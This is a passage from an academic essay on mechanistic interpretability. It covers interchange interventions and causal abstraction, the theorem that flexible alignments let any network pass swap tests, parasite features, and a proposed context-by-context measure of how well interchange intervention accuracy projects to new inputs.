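The code results also suggest that the scores may partly measure how hard a problem is, rather than whether the network used its mechanism on a particular program. A predictor can do well by recognising problems on which the model is generally unreliable, even if it cannot distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones on the same problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the AUC-ROC of every trained method for Qwen fell to about 0.62 in new languages, and the causal methods lost their advantage.

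### Prediction from parts that do not help

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, challenge the idea that good predictors must be causes. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets, using data on which two rules always gave the same answer. The first rule accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. The second also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, so a network's answers on strings like it show which rule it has learned. All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings, but they differed widely on strings like "())(".

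Some networks had an attention head (a component that determines how much each position draws on the others) that tracked where the nesting went wrong. Networks with such a head on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. The researchers then disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if the head helped. Networks with the more common type became better at it, so that type of head interfered with the rule even though its presence predicted that a network would follow it.

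This is a counterexample to the claim that only features a network uses in reaching its answer can predict its behaviour. Like barometers, the heads predicted an outcome they didn't help cause. But they predicted which of many networks would follow a rule, and the researchers needed a large population of networks to find the correlation. Huang and colleagues instead predicted which of a single network's answers would be right. A correlation across networks may be of little use to someone who has one network and wants to know whether to trust its next answer.

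Another of their results is a bigger problem for projecting the outcomes of interventions. Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup routes that compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. An intervention that seems harmless in testing can therefore have a large effect in a new context. They disabled components rather than swapping states between inputs, so the result does not directly contradict the swap experiments, but the same thing could happen with swaps.

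### Whether the same parts are at work

Another way to decide whether a new input belongs to a kind would be to compare the circuits the network uses on each input. This would not require a high-level model. *Inside-Out* takes a related approach with image classifiers, using measures of their circuits to choose between models and to monitor them when the new data is unlabelled.

The evidence on whether circuits stay the same when inputs change is mixed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Intervening on the circuit recovered 83 per cent of the full effect on the choice of verb in the original kind of sentence. The figure stayed between 81 and 88 per cent under most changes to the sentence, but the circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb. By contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit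 Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that sentence templates for the same agreement task divided into two groups in GPT-2, with almost no overlap between the two groups' circuits.

Some of this variation comes from the circuit search rather than the network. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording an instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of the same prompts did. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a search can fail on a question but succeed on a paraphrase, and that the paraphrase's circuit can then work for the original question. So two prompts with different circuits may still share a mechanism.

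The level of detail, which is Craver's problem, matters even more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of large components with circuits made of individual units, across six tasks and five models. With large components, a typical input shared 89 per cent of its circuit with the common circuit for its task, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own (the difference was 0.7 percentage points). With individual units, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but a typical input shared only 4 per cent of its circuit with the common one. Grouping inputs by large components would therefore put nearly all of them in one kind, while grouping them by individual units would make almost every input a kind of its own.

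A circuit can also work well on a set of inputs that do not share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit. That circuit scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means matching the full network. The circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on the sums. The combined circuit contained parts of both, so its success on the whole set did not show that the inputs shared a mechanism.

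## When a flexible alignment makes any network pass

Swap tests can also succeed for the wrong reason if the alignment is too flexible. Distributed alignment search considers only rotations of a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let an alignment re-encode a layer's activations in any reversible way. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network that solves a task then passes as an implementation of every algorithm for that task.

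### Why the theorem holds

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. We could write all the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
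4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm has an alignment under which every swap has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail, because some language models cannot produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

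The proof constructs the alignment as a kind of code book. In a network that solves the price task with bounds of 5 and 10, we first re-encode one layer's activations so that each new coordinate identifies the whole prompt on its own. With two coordinates, the state for a price of 12 could become (12, 12), and the state for a price of 7 could become (7, 7). We let the first coordinate stand for Q, the check against the upper bound, and leave the second as a spare.

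We copy the first coordinate from the run on 7 into the run on 12, which gives (7, 12). No prompt has this code, since the two coordinates agree on every prompt. To continue the run, the alignment has to turn (7, 12) back into activations, and we can choose which ones. The high-level model predicts "yes", because 12 is above the lower bound and Q is now true, so we choose activations that make the network answer "yes". Such activations exist by the third assumption. We fill in the rest of the code book in the same way.

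The alignment has to stay reversible, so each mixed code needs its own activations, and there are always enough. If certain activations clearly produce "yes", so do all activations sufficiently close to them, and there are uncountably many of these. The mixed codes come from pairs of inputs, so there are only countably many. For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction one layer at a time.

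This construction does not depend on how the network compares prices. The code book already contains the algorithm's predictions, and the later layers only turn the chosen activations into a word. If the algorithm used the midpoint between the bounds instead, we would fill in the same code book with its predictions.

### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem guarantees that these alignments exist but not that they can be found, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them, using reversible neural networks as alignments and comparing these with rotations. They began with a small network for the same-or-different task. With rotations, IIA for the two comparisons dropped in the third layer, as in earlier work, but with the flexible alignments it was close to perfect in every layer. The evidence that the network has already combined its two comparisons by the third layer therefore depends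 on considering only rotations. Even when the network had random weights, the most flexible alignment reached an IIA of over 80 per cent.

A second task is a stricter test, because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. The network receives three pairs of objects and should answer "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either of the other pairs does, and answers "true" if both conditions hold. Another checks whether the middle and first pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "true" if either condition holds. Sutter and colleagues used swaps to train one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second.

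| Network trained to use | IIA for its own algorithm, rotation | IIA for the other algorithm, rotation | IIA for either, flexible alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the middle pair | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |
| Two separate combinations | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks. The flexible alignments fitted both algorithms almost equally well, so they could not show which one a network had learned.

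The language model experiments used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was again to find the unrepeated name, and the high-level variable recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second. Only the two larger models ever learn this task, but flexible alignments reached a perfect IIA on untrained models of every size.

The largest model learned to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer alignment scored close to 100 per cent throughout training, including before the first step. Alignments with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and the score for linear alignments rose roughly with the model's accuracy.

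An untrained model does not solve the task, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the code book still suggests why the alignments worked. Whenever the base and the source are different prompts, the swap produces a mixed code, and the alignment can assign any result to it. The network has to produce the answer itself only when the base and the source are the same. Reporting ordinary accuracy alongside IIA would show that a network cannot do the task, but not that it solves the task by a different algorithm.

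Testing on held-out data did not expose the problem either. Sutter and colleagues calculated all these scores on swaps that they had not used to fit the alignment. In the language experiments, no sentence appeared in both sets, but the two sets shared the same names. When the researchers tested the largest model with new names, they could no longer find a successful alignment for the untrained version. For the trained version, the flexible alignment still scored perfectly, and the linear one scored reasonably well. Changing the context therefore distinguished the two networks, which new samples from the old context had not done. The comparison covers only one task and one model, but it agrees with the result for the randomly weighted version of Alpaca's network, whose alignments also stopped working on altered prompts.

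### How far the parallel with grue goes

As with "grue", if we place no restrictions on alignments, then after any finite number of tested swaps we can find two alignments that agree on all of them and disagree on the next. A perfect score for one is therefore no reason to trust its next prediction over the other's.

The parallel fails for the cases already tested. The emeralds that people have examined really are grue, but an untrained Pythia model with perfect IIA does not find the unrepeated name in the tested sentences, because it can't do the task at all. Much of the score comes from the alignment, so the score can mislead us about the tested cases as well as new ones.

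The parallel also fails for the ideal alignment in the theorem. "All emeralds are grue" will presumably turn out to be false in 2050, but the complete code book is correct for every swap between every pair of inputs. It is more like an accurate list of the colour of every emerald, which nobody could write without examining the stones. Anyone who works from a sample has to guess the missing entries, and the guesses for the untrained model were bad when the names were new.

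### Implementation and native alignments

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in the philosophy of mind. They argued that, on a simple account of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program, since we can always pair the object's states with the program's steps. Many philosophers expected that requiring the object's causes and effects to match the program's would rule out such pairings. Geiger, Harding and Icard interpret the new theorem as a stronger version of the earlier argument, because it applies even when the causes and effects match.

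They accept its conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm even if the alignment is bizarre, because the alignment specifies how to control the network and what will result. They think we can hardly ask for more if we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time. But we usually also want to predict how the system will respond to new inputs or change with further training. They argue that the algorithm must then use states that are *native* to the way the system works.

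They give an example of a circuit with an unnatural alignment. The circuit performs the same-or-different task with two internal units. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in the circuit uses D₁. We can nevertheless align the circuit with the algorithm that compares each pair separately:

- B₁, the comparison of the first pair, is the value of D₁.
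- B₂, the comparison of the second pair, is "same" if D₁ is "same" and D₂ is "yes", or if D₁ is "different" and D₂ is "no". Otherwise it is "different".

The second rule always gives the right value, because the answer is "yes" exactly when the two comparisons agree. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so D₁ is "same" and D₂ is "yes", and the first pair differs in the source. We copy B₁ from the source and keep B₂ at "same". D₁ becomes "different", so by the second rule D₂ becomes "no". The output is then "no", as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, although overwriting D₁ by itself would never change the output.

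The swap succeeds because the alignment determines what counts as changing only B₁. In these coordinates, keeping B₂ fixed means changing D₂, the unit that controls the output.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the example of a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces to explain why native states matter. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we can expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows as soon as they can tell up from down. We can't expect the same of the circuit. If D₂ works from a memorised table of shapes and faces, being able to compare arrows would not help it, even though the circuit implements the same algorithm under the unnatural alignment.

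They also cite the currency experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which linear alignments helped to predict when a model would answer correctly. This supports the claim that some alignments help with prediction, but it doesn't tell us how to recognise them beforehand. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not define "native", and suggest that the right restriction may depend on the type of system and the task. If we can recognise native alignments only by their successful predictions, the idea has the same weakness as Quine's appeal to natural kinds.

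### Linear alignments and their failures

The most common restriction is to allow only linear alignments, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* does explicitly because of the theorem. One reason for this choice does not depend on past predictions. Layers of a network combine activations through weighted sums, so a later layer can easily compute the value of a variable that lies along one direction. The network would need additional machinery to decode a variable encoded in a more complicated way. Linear alignments are therefore simple relative to the operations that the network performs.

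The restriction may exclude some real mechanisms. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored each symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. No rotation separates these two variables. They know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers have mostly looked for linear representations.

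A linear alignment can also pass when it should not. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues consider an invented grammar rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Suppose one direction in the network records the subject's gender, g, as −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another direction, n, controls the verb, which is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so n is −1 for each.

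We can describe the same states with the coordinates u = g and w = n − g, which is a reversible linear change. The sentence about the man has u = −1 and w = 0. If we copy u = 1 from the sentence about the woman and keep w at 0, then n = w + u = 1, and the model continues with "are". The verb changes because keeping w fixed forces n to change, just as keeping B₂ fixed changed D₂ in the circuit, but the swap makes it appear that gender controls the verb. A rotation has less freedom, and with these numbers the best one would move n only to 0, the boundary between singular and plural. If the two genders were further apart, a rotation could also change the verb.

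Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature* and prove that a linear alignment can produce one whenever the two directions separate the inputs and control the output clearly enough. They found one for the invented grammar rule in a Pythia model, using alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations.

That example is harmless, since nobody would seriously propose the rule. The other main example is the carry in two-digit addition, which people had proposed as a real variable in Llama-3.1-8B. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the carry from the second into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible alignment picked out a state that passed the swap tests.

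Further tests suggested that the state was not the carry variable. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, a single direction both separated the inputs and changed the verb. Removing the two suspect directions from Llama lowered its accuracy on sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this does not prove that Llama does not use these directions, but it is good evidence that the swaps made them look more important than they are.

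In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, which Sutter and colleagues treat as a special case. It can arise when one direction separates the inputs without affecting the output, and another can affect the output but normally stays inactive. A swap along a line between the two activates the second direction and makes the first look important. Wu and colleagues replied that a network's real representation of a variable may lie partly along a direction that later layers ignore, so using such a direction does not by itself make a swap misleading.

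This reply is reasonable about the geometry, but it does not settle the grammar example, where the objection is that the network does not use gender to choose the number of the verb. We know this from English grammar rather than from the angle between the directions. Sutter and colleagues define parasite features by the causal independence of the two directions, but do not define that independence exactly. Researchers have less background knowledge about a variable such as the carry, so they need other evidence, such as the effect of removing the state.

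### Simplicity, learnability and untrained controls

Another proposal is to prefer simple alignments without requiring them to be linear. The Pythia results provide some support, since simpler alignments succeeded only as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern inclines them towards linear representations, but they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. They also point to a similar debate about classifiers that read information from activations, in which researchers tried measuring a classifier's complexity, or its capacity to memorise, without settling how much complexity to allow. Any such measure also depends on the language used to describe the alignments, and some languages make an unnatural alignment look simple, as Goodman's "bleen" showed for colours.

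We could instead require that researchers be able to learn the alignment from limited data. The code book in the proof would fail this test, because it needs an entry for every pair of inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even reversible networks could not learn the alignments that the theorem guarantees. In the same-or-different experiments, this is true of only one algorithm, the one whose intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. For the other algorithms, the reversible networks learned nearly perfect alignments.

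In the exceptional case, a reversible network trained on 1,000 examples fitted the first-object algorithm with over 99 per cent accuracy on those examples, so it could memorise a small code book. With 1.28 million examples, its accuracy did not exceed 55 per cent, even on the training examples. The small network retained some information about the first object's identity, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. But inputs that agreed on both comparisons could have almost identical activations, so a code book that distinguished them would have to be extremely precise. A flexible alignment can therefore fail, and we can learn something from its failure about how training arranged the network's states.

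Learnability is probably the most useful of these restrictions for making predictions, especially if the test uses new names or changes the context in some other way. But it selects alignments because their earlier predictions succeeded, much as Goodman selected predicates by their record of successful use. That record is evidence that an alignment will continue to work, but it doesn't explain why.

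Comparing the result with an untrained network's easily shows how much of a score the alignment can produce by itself. If the untrained network also scores 100 per cent, the trained network's score is no evidence about its mechanism. This comparison will probably miss parasite features, because they rely on a direction that controls the output, and a network may develop such a direction only through training. A network trained to use a rival algorithm is a more demanding control. In the task with three pairs, it would have shown that the flexible alignments could not distinguish the two algorithms.

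These restrictions bring back part of the problem that invariance was supposed to solve, which was how to find projectible groupings without first deciding which descriptions are natural. If we allow every reversible alignment, the relations in every algorithm survive every swap, so testing which relations survive gives us no reason to favour one grouping over another. Part of the explanation for why a grouping is projectible must then come from the choice of alignment.

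This is not necessarily circular. The case for linear alignments rests partly on the fact that layers compute weighted sums, which we know whether or not any projection has succeeded. Simplicity and learnability have less independent support, and even the case for linearity does not rule out parasite features.

### Which differences between alignments matter

A good restriction may still leave several possible alignments. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one network can align with several algorithms, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also notes that a network and a high-level model do not determine a unique alignment.

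Some of these differences are harmless. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify which ones for high-level models in which each variable corresponds to a block of coordinates and interventions set whole blocks. Suppose P has three coordinates and Q has another three. We can re-encode Q's coordinates among themselves in any reversible way, or move coordinates to new positions, as long as we keep track of which ones belong to Q. Setting the whole block then has the same high-level effect as before. Zaghw and colleagues prove that no other reversible changes preserve every high-level model built on the blocks.

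A change that mixes blocks will break at least one such model. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and we replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they are equal. Setting x₁ to 0 is an ordinary intervention in the old coordinates, but in the new ones it means giving y₁ whatever value x₂ currently has, rather than a fixed value. The unnatural alignment of the circuit has the same fault, because setting B₁ requires giving D₂ a value that depends on B₂. A mixed change can still leave a particular high-level model intact, so finding that an alignment mixes blocks does not by itself show that it is wrong.

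The theorem assumes a given set of blocks, so researchers cannot use it to choose the blocks, but they can use it to compare results. If two researchers find the same subspace for Q but use different coordinates, their swaps of Q will have identical effects. But if one researcher's coordinates for Q contain part of the other's P, the two researchers may predict different answers for the next lira prompt.

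## Interchange intervention accuracy as a measure of projectibility

Suppose two researchers agree on an alignment for the price task, run their swaps and get an IIA of 0.82. They still have to decide how confident this should make them about the next lira prompt. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* makes explicit that IIA is an average over base and source prompts from chosen sets. It can describe those sets well and still be a poor guide to other prompts. This limits its use as a measure of projectibility, though it is convenient because researchers already report it.

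### What a graded measure has to do

A measure of projectibility should rank groupings by how well findings carry over within them. If findings about dollar prompts carry over to euros more reliably than to lira, "prompts in dollars or euros" should score higher than "prompts in dollars or lira". As Khalidi's pairs of predicates suggest, the ranking may depend on the finding, so we also have to specify which finding we are projecting when we score a grouping.

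Scores should be comparable across tasks. If 0.8 is a strong result for prices and a weak one for months, nobody can use it to decide which finding to trust. Finally, the measure should apply to untested cases, because a score that only describes past swaps gives no expectation about new ones.

IIA only partly meets the ranking requirement. It can't be compared across tasks without a correction, and it applies to untested cases only if they come from the same population as the tested ones.

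A projectibility score needs a stated range of contexts, because no measure could cover every possible new case. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar limit. It proposes a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it, based partly on the model's internal states. The organisers consider robustness to every possible alteration intractable, so each question specifies a problem, a model and a type of alteration. Even this restricted question is hard. In a trial with one model, a classifier that read internal states was right 58 per cent of the time and one based on the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Neither classifier used interchange interventions.

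### Whether higher scores go with better predictions

The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared the IIA of various alignments with how well they predicted whether the model's answers were right, again measured by AUC-ROC. AUC-ROC generally rose with IIA until IIA approached 1, after which further increases did not improve prediction. Some states in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly.

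Their explanation for the early layers is that the model probably computes these states easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The month questions show how this could happen, since Llama got some of them wrong after adding correctly. The state for the total affects the answer, but we can't use it to tell right answers from wrong ones if the total is right in both cases.

Another, more general reason may be that Huang and colleagues fitted their alignments only on inputs the model answered correctly. A high IIA therefore shows that the state plays its causal role when the model is right. It doesn't show that the state differs when the model is about to make a mistake, and the prediction depends on that difference.

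This evidence is weaker than Huang and colleagues' phrase "strong correlation" might suggest. They give no correlation coefficient, and the caption of their plot limits the correlation to familiar inputs, although their discussion describes the early-layer states as weak predictors on altered inputs. The points in the plot differ in where and how the researchers located a variable, such as the layer or the number of dimensions, so they help us choose between alignments. To show that IIA ranks groupings of inputs, we would need a similar plot in which each point was a different grouping.

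Huang and colleagues suggest that, if two alignments have a similar IIA, we should prefer the one with the higher AUC-ROC. This is sensible for someone who wants to predict correctness, but it implies that IIA alone isn't enough to decide which alignment to project from.

IIA can also fail to distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty measures on systems whose correct high-level explanations are known, including a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, and an old microprocessor. It also includes six small tests, each with a correct explanation and a subtly wrong one. IIA told the explanations apart in only two tests. In one of the tests it failed, a variable left out of the explanation influenced the result. The only measures that passed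 all six tests also disturbed the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

An omitted influence matters for projection because it may vary little in the tested prompts but widely in new ones. For example, if the bounds in the tested prompts are always 5 and 10, swaps of Q cannot show whether the state for Q works with other bounds.

### Two mechanisms behind one score

An IIA of 0.82 can come from very different networks. Suppose that 90 per cent of the test prompts are in dollars and 10 per cent are in lira, and that every price is above the lower bound, so the answer depends only on Q. The network stores Q along a single direction, but positive values mean "true" for dollars and "false" for lira. Swaps within a currency then always succeed, and swaps between currencies always fail, because the network reads the copied value the wrong way round. If we draw the base and the source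 independently,

IIA = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

Suppose another network handles both currencies the same way, but 18 per cent of its swaps fail at random. Its IIA is also 0.82.

The two networks support different predictions about a new prompt. Suppose we swap its state with those of 20 dollar prompts. In the network with two mechanisms, all 20 swaps succeed or all 20 fail, so we can predict the rest from one swap. In the other network, about 16 succeed, and a failure doesn't help us predict the next swap.

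They also respond differently to a change in the mix of prompts.

| New prompts | IIA with two mechanisms | IIA with random failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lira | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 50% lira | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 100% lira | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The last row is the most misleading for someone who wants to project from dollars. Every swap between a lira prompt and a dollar prompt fails, but swaps among lira prompts all succeed, which makes the alignment seem to have carried over perfectly. We have to swap states between the contexts as well as within the new one to find out whether the new context shares the old mechanism.

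Such mixtures occur. Li and colleagues found that an IIA of 0.78 in their formula task came from two groups of inputs, and they remark that intermediate scores are especially hard to interpret. A score close to 1 limits the size of a hidden group but doesn't rule out a small one. If a second mechanism handles 1 per cent of inputs, IIA is still 0.98.

### The mean and the minimum

Averaging over contexts causes a similar problem. One alignment might score 0.85 in each of four languages, while another scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.4. Both have a mean of 0.85, but the second has a minimum of 0.4. The mean is appropriate if the next prompt is equally likely to be in any of the four languages, but if the network will be used only in the fourth, the second alignment's mean greatly overstates its accuracy there.

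The uneven scores are more useful in one way, because they suggest a better grouping. Without the fourth language, the other three form a group in which every tested swap succeeded. But we would have chosen that group by its results, as with emeroses, so we would need new swaps to estimate how often swaps within it succeed.

To measure the error of a causal abstraction, Zennaro and colleagues take the largest error over all interventions, while Méloux and colleagues take the average, partly because it is easier to estimate from a sample. Sampling error can lower the worst score even when all contexts are equally good. Suppose all four languages have a true score of 0.85 and we run 100 independent swaps in each. The lowest observed score will be about 0.81 on average, and with twenty languages about 0.78. A low minimum can therefore result from testing many contexts with few swaps in each,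 so it needs a margin of error before anyone concludes that one context is worse than the rest.

### Removing chance

Raw scores are also hard to compare because some tasks are easier to pass by luck. If c is the score that chance alone would give, we can rescale IIA so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

corrected score = (IIA − c) / (1 − c)

With two equally likely answers, c is 0.5, and a raw score of 0.78 becomes 0.28/0.5 = 0.56. With ten equally likely answers, c is 0.1, and the same raw score becomes 0.76.

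A fixed threshold doesn't account for the number of possible answers. Mechanistic Validity's *Counterfactual DAS / Interchange Intervention Accuracy*, a guide to these tests, uses such a threshold, treating an IIA above 0.9 as a sign that the circuit faithfully implements the variable.

Correcting for the random rotations in the Alpaca experiments lowers the two best raw scores from 0.90 and 0.86 to 0.80 and 0.72, but it lowers the other two from about 0.7 to only about 0.25. The raw scores therefore make the weaker models look much closer to the stronger ones than they are.

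A state with no effect on the answer can score far above guessing if many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so guessing isn't always the right baseline. In the small network with two rotated inputs, where a wrong alignment had an IIA of 0.94, twelve of the sixteen swaps should not change the answer, so a state with no effect would score 0.75. If IIA is rescaled so that this baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, the wrong alignment's score falls from 0.94 to 0.75.

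If no swap should change the answer, as in the groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, doing nothing scores 1. The formula then divides by zero, so the score is undefined, which is appropriate.

We could also set c to the score that the same search reaches on an untrained network. These baselines can differ widely, so corrected scores are comparable across tasks only if researchers use the same kind of baseline for every task.

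### Sampling error and certified scores

Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of swaps, so the observed score differs somewhat from the score they would get by running every swap in the population. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to put guaranteed limits on that difference. The researcher first declares a population, which consists of a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and then samples from it at random. For n independent swaps, the true score lies within

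√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed score with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. The margin is then 0.14 with 100 swaps and 0.043 with 1,000, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400 swaps.

This formula assumes that the researcher chose n beforehand. Someone who checks the score every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good has several chances to get a good score by luck. Asiaee therefore gives wider margins that hold at every possible stopping point at once. The simplest version replaces δ with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These values add up to δ over all n, so the total risk stays at 5 per cent however often we check. The margin at 1,000 swaps becomes 0.095. A more elaborate method narrows the margin when the results vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, it reduced the number of runs needed to certify a score by a factor of 10 to 30.

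Asiaee's framework also lets researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. It weights each result to correct for how often they chose that kind of swap, so the average still refers to the declared population. A researcher who tests K alignments and reports the best one can divide δ by K, which widens each margin enough to allow for the selection.

The guarantee covers only the declared population, and the choice of population can matter more than sampling error. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each swap copied a random selection of the kept units from one image's run to another's. The best simplified version agreed with the original network in 99.0 per cent of swaps when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being copied, but in only 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Both figures are accurate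 for their own population of swaps, so anyone comparing IIA between two tasks also has to check that the swaps were equally severe.

For the price task, a certificate based on dollar prompts lets us predict the success rate of further swaps between dollar prompts drawn in the same way. If we add lira prompts to the population, the certificate covers the average over both currencies but not the score for lira alone. Asiaee adds that the method addresses estimation and does not settle whether the chosen score and abstraction capture the real mechanism.

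Swaps that share prompts are not independent, so the formula can give a margin that is far too small. For the earlier network that reads Q in opposite ways for dollars and lira, we can form 9,900 ordered pairs from 100 prompts. If 10 per cent of the prompts in the population use lira, the sample could easily contain 7 or 13 lira prompts. IIA would then be about 0.87 or 0.77, whereas the formula for 9,900 independent swaps gives a margin of 0.014. Drawing new prompts for every swap avoids this problem but takes more runs.

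Detecting rare failures requires large samples too. If a proportion p of swaps fail, the chance that n independent swaps all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, so we need about 3/p swaps to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. For p = 0.01, this is about 300. For the hand-built network whose limit showed up in about one swap in a million, it is about three million. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this kind of relation in networks built to rank the numbers in a list. Their wrong explanation gave a different answer only when the first number was the smallest, which is rarer in longer lists. The number of interventions they needed rose in proportion to the list's length, as expected from the rarity of the failure.

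Sampling can also change which mechanism researchers find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that a component's measured causal effect varies greatly from input to input, and that small changes to the data can produce very different circuits. They studied circuits rather than DAS, but it seems sensible to check alignments for the same instability. A margin of error around IIA is calculated for a fixed alignment, so it doesn't show whether another sample of prompts would produce a different one.

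### A context-by-context measure

We propose combining these parts into a better measure. None of the works we draw on proposes or tests the whole combination.

1. List the contexts of interest before running any swaps, and set some of them aside.
2. Fit one alignment on the remaining contexts, choose its layer and size with separate pairs of prompts, and then freeze it.
3. In every context, including those set aside, swap states with prompts from the fitting contexts in both directions. Make sure that about half of the swaps should change the answer.
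4. Correct each context's score for chance, and give it a margin of error that allows for the number of contexts.
5. Report all the scores, the lowest score among the contexts set aside, and the complexity of the alignment.

*PLOT* uses separate pairs for fitting, for choosing settings and for the final test. This prevents researchers from reporting a score on pairs they used to improve it, but all three sets can still come from one context. Holding out whole contexts is a more demanding test, and *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* provides a particularly strict design for it.

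That 2026 paper describes fitting interventions on a language model, then adding invented nouns such as "wug" and "wugs" to its vocabulary and testing the same interventions on them. The new words cannot have influenced the fit because they were added after it.

This example uses invented numbers for the price task to show how the measure works. Suppose a state with no effect on the answer would score 0.5 in every context.

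| Context | Use | Raw IIA | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | fitting | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Euros | fitting | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Pounds | held out | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| French wording | held out | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Lira, prices under 20 | held out | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The mean raw score is 0.88, but the lowest corrected score among the held-out contexts is 0.40, for lira. With 1,000 independent swaps in each context, and δ divided by five so that all the margins hold simultaneously, each raw score has a margin of about 0.05. The correction doubles this to 0.10, so the corrected score for lira lies between about 0.30 and 0.50. Sampling error can't explain the gap between lira and pounds. These results support projecting across dollars, euros and pounds with some confidence, but they also give good reason to test lira prompts separately.

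Accuracy scores should be reported with the alignment's complexity, because a sufficiently flexible alignment can make any network pass. Researchers could state whether the alignment is linear, how many dimensions it uses, and how well the same search does on an untrained network. There is no agreed way to convert these facts into a penalty, so reporting them beside the scores seems better than lowering the scores. *PLOT* avoids the problem in some of its comparisons by limiting competing methods to the same number of dimensions, and we could compare groupings the same way.

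The measure improves on IIA most clearly in ranking, because it can distinguish a mechanism that works moderately well everywhere from one that fails completely in one place. To test its rankings, researchers would need many groupings, each with a score and an independent record of how well some other finding, such as which typos cause errors, carried over. Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that the relation between the score and how well the other finding carries over could be weak for states that the network computes equally well whether or not its answer is right.

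### Contexts of a new type

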